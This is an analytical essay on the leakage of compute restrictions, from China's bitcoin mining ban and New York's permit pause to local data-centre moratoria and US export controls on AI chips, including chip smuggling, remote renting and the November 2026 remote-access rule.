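Most miners join a pool, a service that combines their guesses and splits the winnings. The pool can see each mine's internet address and usually infer its country. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few pools add up their hash rate by country and send the totals to the researchers, who never see the addresses. The researchers assume that the rest of the network has the same geographic spread. The pools in the sample handled between 32 and 38 percent of the network, and most of them had started in China.

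The method misplaces miners who connect through another country. In January 2022 the map showed 3 percent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland, although the Cambridge team knew of no significant mines in either. It had also shown 30 EH/s of mining returning to China between August and September 2021, more than anyone could have built in hidden mines in one month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that many Chinese miners had never stopped, but had connected through foreign servers during the crackdown and returned to Chinese ones when they felt safer, because a slow connection costs a miner money.

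The August figures for other countries were probably too high, because some of the machines that seemed to be in America or Kazakhstan were still in China. China's 21 percent share for January may be too low for the same reason.

### Working out how much moved

Bitcoin's payout is unusual in that it doesn't depend on how many machines compete for it, and this pushes leakage towards 100 percent. In 2021 the network paid out about 900 new coins a day, so a mine running 1 EH/s in a network of 150 earned about six. If a ban removed 38 percent of the network, the same mine would earn almost ten a day once the difficulty of the puzzle had adjusted. The extra profit attracts new machines in other countries until it is gone. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, conclude that the hash rate should return to its old level unless the ban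 permanently lowers bitcoin's price.

Miners in every other country gained from China's ban, so there is no comparison group, and an analyst has to assume how large the network would have been without the ban. All Chinese mining after the ban was hidden, so it counts as leakage, just like mining that moved abroad. Beyond that assumption, the leakage estimate therefore needs only China's earlier share, 46 percent, and the size of the network, which anyone can work out from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. Miners who disguise their country don't affect the estimate.

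| Month | Expected network (EH/s) | Actual network | Open Chinese mining lost (D) | Mining that moved or hid (M) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 150 | 121 | 69 | 40 | 58% |
| January 2022 | 188 | 188 | 86 | 86 | 100% |
| January 2022 | 220 | 188 | 101 | 69 | 68% |

The first row assumes that, without the ban, the network would have stayed at its early 2021 size, with 81 EH/s outside China. The actual total was 121 EH/s, so 40 EH/s had moved or gone into hiding within about two months. The second row follows the theory that the prize alone sets the size of the network, and the third assumes that miners would have kept adding machines if China had left them alone. Either of these could be right for January, but leakage was at least two thirds in both cases.

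The ban was more effective at moving mining out of China. If the network would have been 188 EH/s even without the ban, China would have had about 86 EH/s of it, but Cambridge found about 40 EH/s. By that estimate, more than half of the mining left the country.

The ban may have done harm as a climate measure. Miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower, and many went to Kazakhstan, which generates 87 percent of its electricity from fossil fuels. Before the ban, Sang and colleagues (reviewed by Ibañez and colleagues) predicted that global emissions from mining would fall by 0.2 percent if miners spread out in proportion to existing mines, and rise by 4.4 percent if they moved wherever was most profitable. Research after the ban, cited by the Cambridge team, suggested that Bitcoin's footprint had got worse.

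### China's share since 2022

Cambridge has not updated its map since January 2022. In 2024 it surveyed mining companies instead, and the 49 that answered ran about 48 percent of the network. They reported 75 percent of their activity in the United States and none in China, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The report warns that American companies were much more willing to take part. Miners breaking Chinese law were also unlikely to respond.

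The most recent estimates come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners and combines pool data with what it knows about machine sales and software. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts the American share at 36.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Russia's at 17.2 percent and China's at 12.2 percent. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1 percent in late 2025, before officials in Xinjiang closed more mines that December. The closures took about 13 percent of Chinese capacity offline, according to an earlier update by Philpot.

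China's 12.2 percent comes to about 115 EH/s, up from about 69 before the ban. Newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so Chinese mines may still be using less power than in 2021. But five years after the national ban, officials are still finding mines to close, even though the government closely controls the electricity companies.

### Why miners could leave so quickly

Chinese miners were used to moving before the ban. They took their machines to Sichuan every rainy season for cheap hydropower, and to coal-rich Xinjiang when the rivers ran low. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 percent during the wet season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55 to 10 percent.

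Bitcoin mining machines are small enough to move by truck, and some already sit in shipping containers. A mine needs an internet connection and electricity, which can come from a gas well with no link to the grid. It has few staff and no customers nearby. Companies in other countries rented space and power to owners who had nowhere to run their machines. The owners were in a hurry because a machine lasts two to five years and earns nothing while switched off.

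Even so, a mine can't go just anywhere. Northern Kazakhstan has spare power but gets down to −40°C. Estecahandy found that snow got into the containers and ruined the machines, so mines there needed proper buildings.

### What the move did to Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan had supported bitcoin mining since 2019, and a government report in October 2021 predicted $1.5 billion in tax from the industry over five years (McGregor 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*). Its recorded share of the network had already grown from 1.4 percent in September 2019 to 8.2 percent in April 2021, before the ban. After Beijing's announcement, a sales manager at one of the largest Kazakh hosting companies told Estecahandy that he got dozens of calls a day from China. Trucks full of machines crossed the border, and Kazakhstan's recorded share reached 18 percent in August.

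Kazakhstan's electricity demand normally grew by 1 or 2 percent a year, but in 2021 it rose by about 8 percent. The south, where many smaller mines settled, depends on old power lines that can't carry enough electricity from the north. Blackouts began in July. The energy minister proposed limiting miners to 100 megawatts in total, less than a single large mine in the north could use. In October the grid operator began rationing after three big coal plants shut down, according to the journalist Almaz Kumenov. On 25 January 2022 southern Kazakhstan lost power for about twelve hours, along with neighbouring Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022) reported that the grid operator had already ordered a halt to planned supplies for miners until the end of the month.

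The grid was already decrepit when the newcomers arrived. They made its problems worse, and Kazakhstan got little in return. Officials thought that unregistered mines might be using twice as much electricity as registered ones. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained that the country was second in the world for mining but saw practically no financial return. One owner of small mines told Estecahandy that she had declared them and paid the tax, but police still came to close them. She said an officer laughed and told her she shouldn't have declared them.

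By March 2022 the authorities had closed 106 mines, some linked to relatives and allies of the previous president. A 2023 law required miners to get licences and to send at least 55 percent of their coins through approved services in the capital, where officials could trace and tax them. Philpot now puts the country at about 15 EH/s, outside the world's top ten. Some of the miners who came from China had moved on to Russia and the United States within a year. In October 2021 the governor of Irkutsk, in Siberia, complained to Moscow that electricity use at household prices had risen by 159 percent in a year, according to Fortune (2021).

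### New York's pause on gas-fired mines

New York's restriction was narrower. Some companies had bought old power plants to run mines on the same site, and burning gas to make electricity requires an air permit from the state's environmental department. On 22 November 2022 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that stopped the department from issuing new permits for such plants for two years. Mines that bought electricity from the grid could carry on and expand, including the many in the north of the state that used hydropower. The law exempted plants that had already applied for permits.

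One of those was the state's best-known mine, Greenidge, a former coal plant on Seneca Lake that had switched to gas and begun mining bitcoin on site. In June 2022, five months before the pause, the department had refused to renew its air permit because of the state's climate law. Greenidge appealed and kept mining. In November 2024 a state judge overturned the refusal, and the pause expired the same month. A year later the department and the company settled on a new permit that requires the plant to cut its emissions.

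Cambridge's map put New York's share of American mining at 9.8 percent at the end of 2021, and figures from Foundry, the largest American mining pool, put it at about 9 percent in mid-2023. The pause therefore does not seem to have driven out much mining, but it was meant only to stop owners from restarting other old plants. There is no good estimate of how many would have done so. A permit rule of this kind is easy to enforce because a power plant can't be hidden or moved, but it affects only the few miners who need the permit.

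### Pauses on data centres

Hochul used permits again in 2026, this time for AI. On 14 July she signed an executive order that created the first statewide pause on large data centres. The pause covers sites that draw 50 megawatts or more and lasts up to a year while officials write rules to protect electricity customers and the environment (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*).

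Cities and counties had started earlier. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction, although governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named Arizona, Kansas, New Hampshire, Ohio and Oklahoma as the most likely to be next. In one week of September, eight more places approved pauses and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*). Prince William County in Virginia moved to end the right to build data centres on suitably zoned land without special approval.

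Voters mostly agree with the restrictions. Of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided in 2026 by 4 November, 46 had results that favoured tighter control, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Six days after the election, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027 to give officials time to study land use. The city won't accept applications for rezoning or building permits to build, expand or operate a data centre. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, notes that many governments now act before any developer has proposed a project.

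In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause on the construction of AI data centres. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would stop construction until Congress passes safeguards. It has not become law.

### Did the projects die or move?

Local opposition stops some projects. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, including $18 billion blocked. Heatmap's research service counted at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as the year before. Both counts predate most of the pauses. They measure only part of D, the loss at home, and overstate even that, because developers often pursue several sites for one data centre and a delayed project may still go ahead. Neither count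 shows where the investment goes next.

In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. Three months later the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant approved 15 more Microsoft data-centre buildings. Microsoft was already building there, so some of that expansion would have happened anyway, but the objections in Caledonia did not keep the company out of the region.

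In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a planned data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city, and redesigned the project to cool its machines mostly with air. The refusal therefore reduced the project's planned water use, a large part of what residents had objected to.

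A small town may have the legal power to refuse a data centre but lack the money to defend its decision in court. The board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a huge data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued, and within weeks the township settled and let construction begin.

### Moving a mine and moving a data centre

The data centres at issue in Caledonia and Saline Township had not been built yet. Moving one that is already running would cost far more than moving a bitcoin mine.

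| | Bitcoin mine | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Building | A shed or a shipping container | A purpose-built hall, often with liquid cooling |
| Power | Spare or off-grid power will do, and the mine can switch off at once | Steady power under a long contract, often after years of waiting for a grid connection |
| Network | An ordinary internet connection | Thousands of chips wired closely together, plus high-capacity fibre to the outside |
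| Security | Guards against theft of machines | Also has to protect the model's parameters and customers' data |
| Customers | None | Contracts that may fix a delivery date or a country |

By a rough calculation, an AI data centre costs about 40 times as much as a bitcoin mine that uses the same power. A 100-megawatt mine with the newest machines makes about 6 million trillion guesses per second (6 EH/s). At around $15 per trillion guesses per second, the machines cost about $90 million, and the site might add $40 million. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so 100 megawatts would cost more than $5 billion. Roughly $2 billion of that is buildings and equipment that would stay behind. If the remaining $3.5 billion of chips lose their value over five years, each month they spend in storage costs the owner almost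 $60 million. The miner with idle machines gives up about $5 million a month in revenue at mid-2026 prices.

So a government that closed a working AI data centre would probably destroy more of the centre's value than it would push elsewhere. Almost no one has proposed such closures, and the pauses apply mainly to new construction, where the developer has not yet spent the money.

A new training site can be almost anywhere with enough power, because no customer is waiting for an answer while a model trains. The finished model is also easy to send. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under half an hour. OpenAI put its first giant training site in Abilene, Texas, and sells its models around the world. Answering customers' questions is slightly more tied to place, because some laws and contracts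 require data to stay in a country, but crossing an ocean adds only a fraction of a second to an answer.

Developers can also get round a pause by converting old bitcoin mines, which already have land and a grid connection, the two things that take longest to get. Publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts to host AI and similar computing, according to Philpot, and some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue from it. Whether a pause stops a conversion depends on its wording. Edmond's pause covers expansion and operation as well as new buildings, while a rule that blocks only new buildings would not stop a conversion. Developers could also install newer chips in their existing data centres, which adds computing power without a building permit.

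A county's pause on new sites probably has very high leakage, because the next county is nearby and may draw power from the same grid. The residents may not mind, since they wanted to keep the noise and water use out of their own county. A pause across the United States would be harder to escape. Developers would need gigawatts of spare power in another country, which few places have ready, so they would probably lose a year or more before foreign sites could replace the lost ones. The Gulf states and Norway already host or plan large AI sites, but how much training could move there would also depend on US export licences for advanced chips.

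## Controls on AI chips and rented computing

A county that pauses data centres controls only its own land, so a developer can try the next county. A limit on AI chips applies everywhere, because no data centre can train AI without them. Developers also have few suppliers. Nvidia and its main American competitors, including Google and Amazon, all rely on TSMC to make their chips. Three companies make almost all the fast memory that the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits.

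US export law covers American products and also foreign ones made with certain American technology, software or equipment, including the AI chips TSMC makes in Taiwan. The law continues to apply after a sale, in any country. If a Malaysian data centre sells its Nvidia servers to a company in China, it needs a US licence, just as Nvidia would if it sold them there directly. China, by contrast, lost control of mining machines once they crossed into Kazakhstan.

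That claim is harder to enforce. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, bought smuggled chips, switched to Chinese-made chips, and trained their models on the outputs of American models.

### Limits that kept changing

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It wanted to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on data exchange and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the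 length in bits of the numbers it processes, which restricted both chips. The bureau also began to require licences for sales to Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries in other countries.

In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, the bureau published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with caps for most countries, and would also have covered the parameters of some closed models. Chipmakers and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months.

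In January 2026 the bureau made it easier to sell some chips to China. Its default had been to refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200, but it now reviews applications case by case, subject to a cap on volume and the 25 percent tariff. Guidance in May 2026 again addressed Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which still need a licence to buy.

The legal power behind these controls comes from a 2018 statute that both parties supported, and it survived the change of president in 2025. The limits on which chips can be sold have been unstable. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule, and in July it said it would allow them again. A Chinese company planning a data centre could not know which chips it would be able to buy a year later, so it had good reason to find a supplier that Washington does not control.

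### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent access to it over a network. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Reuters found in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000 for an Amazon cloud account to use servers with restricted Nvidia chips.

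The business soon grew beyond university projects. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips for a data centre in Jakarta, where a Shanghai start-up was going to use them. A year later the newspaper reported that large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the Malaysia report and argues that most of what the report describes was a system the US government had chosen. This argument has some merit, since the bureau had published its position on renting and Nvidia's sales to Malaysia broke no rule.

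Chinese companies tried to rent more computing abroad as a new rule approached, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Some had contacted data-centre operators about reserving capacity, and one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock it in. Reuters relied on three unnamed people. If they are right, offshore renting was unusually high just before the rule, and using November 2026 as a baseline will overstate the fall in renting after it.

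### How many chips did smugglers move?

Selling restricted chips into China without a licence was always illegal, and estimates of how many got there vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is somewhat more than the capacity planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and equals roughly a million H100-class chips if each accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

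Customs records provide part of the evidence. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. Nanos and colleagues found that China recorded imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reported sending to China.

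That gap includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. To distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, the analysts divided the value of the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia by their number. The average was $350,000 to $450,000, about what a server with eight advanced AI chips costs. They estimate that the trade visible in public statistics is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. But an average price can't identify a particular shipment, and any licensed AI servers would have similar prices. SemiAnalysis also sells the data behind the estimate. The figures don't show chips smuggled from the United States, which SemiAnalysis says is the largest source.

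Smuggling seems to have replaced only part of what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Nvidia used to earn at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue in China. A fifth of that revenue in the year to January 2026 would have been about $39 billion, so $11 billion of smuggled chips would give a rough leakage rate of 28 percent. The true rate could be higher, because customs data miss some routes, or lower, because Nvidia's sales grew in 2026 and sales to China would probably have grown too.

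Prosecutors have brought larger cases as the trade has grown. In October 2025 a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some of which workers had relabelled with an invented brand name. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that much of the equipment went on to China, and that the men set up dummy servers to fool inspectors.

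### The Megaspeed investigation

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to establish where chips went. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. American and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Press reports put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

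After two years, nobody has shown in court that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The company says repeated inspections found no violation, and Nvidia says investigators debunked the claims in 2025 (China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026)). Singapore's police investigated whether Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had made false declarations over server purchases. They found too little evidence of an offence but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

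The case became a political problem in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting a relationship with Alice Huang, whom some American officials suspect of passing information to Beijing. Beijing denies it, and Reuters could not verify it. Jensen Huang had returned to his post by early December. In the meantime, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported on other buyers who were not supposed to have the chips, and the government closed both the legal and illegal routes to getting them.

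### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It does not declare renting to be an export. It regulates the chips instead, so that a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer them within a foreign country when all of these conditions hold:

1. The product is an advanced AI chip, or a server or other product that contains one.
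2. The chips will go to a data centre that provides computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.
3. The data centre will provide those companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.
4. The company moving the chips has "knowledge" of this.

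Under export law, a company counts as knowing something if it actually knows it or deliberately ignores a high probability that it is true, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking who a data centre's customers are. The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them, so it works as a customer check even though it regulates hardware.

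The rule also applies if a buyer's plans change. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the licence requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export, and that the rule still covers a chip built into a foreign product.

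Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". American officials can't easily switch off a server in Johor, but its owner will want newer chips in a few years. The threat is much weaker for an operator that plans to sell its chips and close. Officials will consider each licence application individually, so the rule does not ban renting outright.

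Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social network or products for an online shop, are exempt. This exemption is probably hard to enforce. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's leading AI developers, can use the same kind of chip to recommend videos or to train a chatbot. A data-centre operator would have to inspect its customer's work to tell which use it was, and cloud customers usually insist on privacy.

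A separate part requires a licence for almost any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use it. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reporting as monthly. A local cloud company in Malaysia now has to apply for chips that Microsoft can ship to its own site there without a licence, so the rule may move Malaysian business to American companies as well as block Chinese customers. The rule also covers chip factories, because a Chinese designer can order chips abroad under another company's name. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese company, Sophgo, after a part it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

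The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It took effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster finds some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rental deals were already illegal open to challenge.

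Congress could settle the legal question by making remote access subject to export law. The Remote Access Security Act would do this, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but lapsed without a Senate vote. The Senate had still not passed the new version in early December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among upcoming legislation. The Washington Sun reported that month, in "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls", that Congress was also considering tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

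### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

The threshold sounds enormous, but it corresponds to a small data hall. Nvidia's published speeds give the number of chips for two widely used models:

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations per second | 989, on 16-bit numbers | 4,500, on 8-bit numbers |
| TPP of one chip | about 15,800 | 36,000 |
| Chips that reach 12,000,000 | about 760 | about 335 |

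About 760 H100s and their cooling draw roughly one megawatt. Renting the chips at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost $1.4 million a month. The Jakarta data centre's 2,300 chips total more than 80 million TPP, about seven times the threshold.

A patient developer can still train a useful model with 760 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s at the arithmetic involved. On 760 chips, the run would take about 3,670 hours, or five months, not counting the experiments that came before it. Leading developers now use far more computing, so the threshold makes it very hard to keep up with the best American models.

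A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres, because the limit applies to what one data centre provides, or a group of linked ones that operators can run over a network as a unified whole. Ten separate sites are poorly suited to training one model, which needs thousands of chips in constant contact, and connecting them closely enough to train together would probably make them count as linked. Separate sites can still answer users' questions, because each can handle its own share. Consistent with this, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them overseas.

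### Customer checks at crypto exchanges

For years, crypto exchanges have had to deal with customers who split their business. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a firm to identify its customers, reached American exchanges through FinCEN's 2013 guidance. They spread abroad mainly through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In 2019 it asked its members to require exchanges to identify customers and pass on the names of senders and recipients when coins move between firms. A country that falls short risks being put on the body's public list of weak jurisdictions, which makes foreign banks wary of it. By June 2025, 99 jurisdictions had passed or were passing laws on sharing those names.

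The November rule relies on a similar threat. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Other governments may be slower to help with this rule than with the task force's standard, which its many members apply to themselves. Only the United States is making this demand, and it gains commercially when customers leave Malaysian clouds for American ones.

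Binance was the largest exchange to resist identity checks. It avoided naming a headquarters, and until August 2021 anyone with an email address could open an account and withdraw up to two bitcoins a day, then worth about $90,000, without proving who they were. Customers who wanted to withdraw more could open another account with a different email address.

American prosecutors could reach Binance because it had courted American customers. On 21 November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. The sum included about $1.6 billion it had earned from American users and $899 million equal to the value of trades between American and Iranian users. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The company also accepted outside monitors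 and agreed to leave the American market completely.

Customers who wanted to stay anonymous could still use other offshore exchanges. KuCoin did not require identification until August 2023, and prosecutors counted about 1.5 million registered American users there. It pleaded guilty in January 2025, more than a year after the Binance case, and agreed to pay nearly $300 million.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime. The provision on linked data centres partly prevents splitting in computing, since an operator can't divide one large cluster into several small ones on paper. But nobody adds up what a single customer rents from unrelated operators, and a Chinese developer that splits its orders is mostly beyond the reach of American prosecutors. To close this gap, Washington would have to require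 operators to report their Chinese customers to a common register, as crypto exchanges now share customers' names.

A company can also change its status under the rule by moving, because the rule depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025. A newly formed company with a local director could hide a Chinese user more cheaply. Crypto exchanges face the same problem when someone opens an account with a borrowed identity, but a cloud provider has fewer large customers and can examine each one more closely.

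### The checks that American clouds never had to make

Chips that stay in the United States are not exports, so the November rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing in Virginia. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may also build its own data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers, and the foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks. The identity checks rested on an executive order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement on one President Biden signed in October 2023.

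The department had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, which removed the basis for the training reports, and the department did not finish the identity checks that year either. If it had, some foreign customers would probably have moved to clouds outside the United States, since the duty fell on American companies and their resellers. But moving would have been hard for a customer who wanted thousands of chips, because American companies held the largest blocks of them.

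A Malaysian data centre must now find out who ultimately owns a customer that wants 1,000 chips, while an American one has no equivalent duty under export law. The January 2024 approach is better suited to a government worried about what a model can do, because it would have covered what foreign customers were training as well as where they came from.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

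Chinese developers have blamed the controls for holding them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips and going back to Nvidia's. "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026) reports that Moonshot, another leading developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. That forecast comes from unnamed sources, and Chinese companies have a commercial interest in persuading Washington that the controls do harm.

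The November rule quickly affected its first target, the data centres. Nanos and colleagues collected reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put related loans on hold, though nobody had ordered the banks to do so. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This figure measures business lost in the restricted places (D), some of which may reappear in American clouds, in smaller sites or in countries the rule does not name. The rule's leakage rate can't be estimated until these alternatives have had time to grow.

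The gap between Chinese and American models has not widened as much as the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. This could mean that the controls failed, or that without them China would have caught up or taken the lead. Chinese companies also had the A800s and H800s they bought before October 2023, and developers there have become very good at training models with less computing power, as DeepSeek did with V3. None of this settles the argument, because there is no way to observe how China would have done without the controls.

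Chinese-made chips could be the longest-lasting substitute. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Critics of the controls, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, say they have given Huawei a protected market. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's market fell from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. Defenders reply that Beijing had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since 2014 and would have continued anyway. They add that Huawei's main problem is making enough chips, not finding buyers. This seems right for now, because extra demand can't do much to raise Huawei's output while American and Dutch limits on chipmaking machines hold. But every year gives Chinese toolmakers more time to replace those machines.

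Distillation is another way around chip controls. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the computing that went into those answers, so the copier needs fewer chips to reach a similar level. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spreading requests across accounts in this way is similar to how Binance's users could split their withdrawals.

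Chip limits cannot prevent distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers of closed models can limit it by checking their customers, but someone who asks thousands of hard questions may be copying the model or just using it heavily. Distillation is better for catching up than for getting ahead, because the copier needs a stronger model to learn from. It can make a chip shortage less damaging, but a company that wants to lead still needs chips for its own experiments.

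### Could chip controls steer American developers?

The controls have targeted rival states from the beginning. The bureau justifies them by what China's military and intelligence services might do with advanced AI, such as designing weapons or running cyberattacks, and it decides who needs a licence mostly by nationality. The controls have never made a safety test a condition of buying chips, and an American company can buy as many as it can pay for and train whatever it likes at home, however dangerous.

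American developers would be physically easier to control through chip sales than foreign ones. They buy from the same few suppliers, own large buildings and could hardly smuggle in 100,000 chips unnoticed. The obstacle is legal, because export law covers goods that leave the country. The closest attempt used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Biden's October 2023 order relied on it to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked the order before the bureau had set up regular reporting. Using chip sales to impose conditions on American developers would probably take a new statute, and a Congress able to pass one could regulate the developers directly.

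Export licences can affect American companies when they build abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required the large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States in return for easier exports. The November rule exempts American companies in the five added countries but makes them report on what they ship. A future administration could demand more in exchange for a licence, such as security against theft of model parameters or notice before a large training run.

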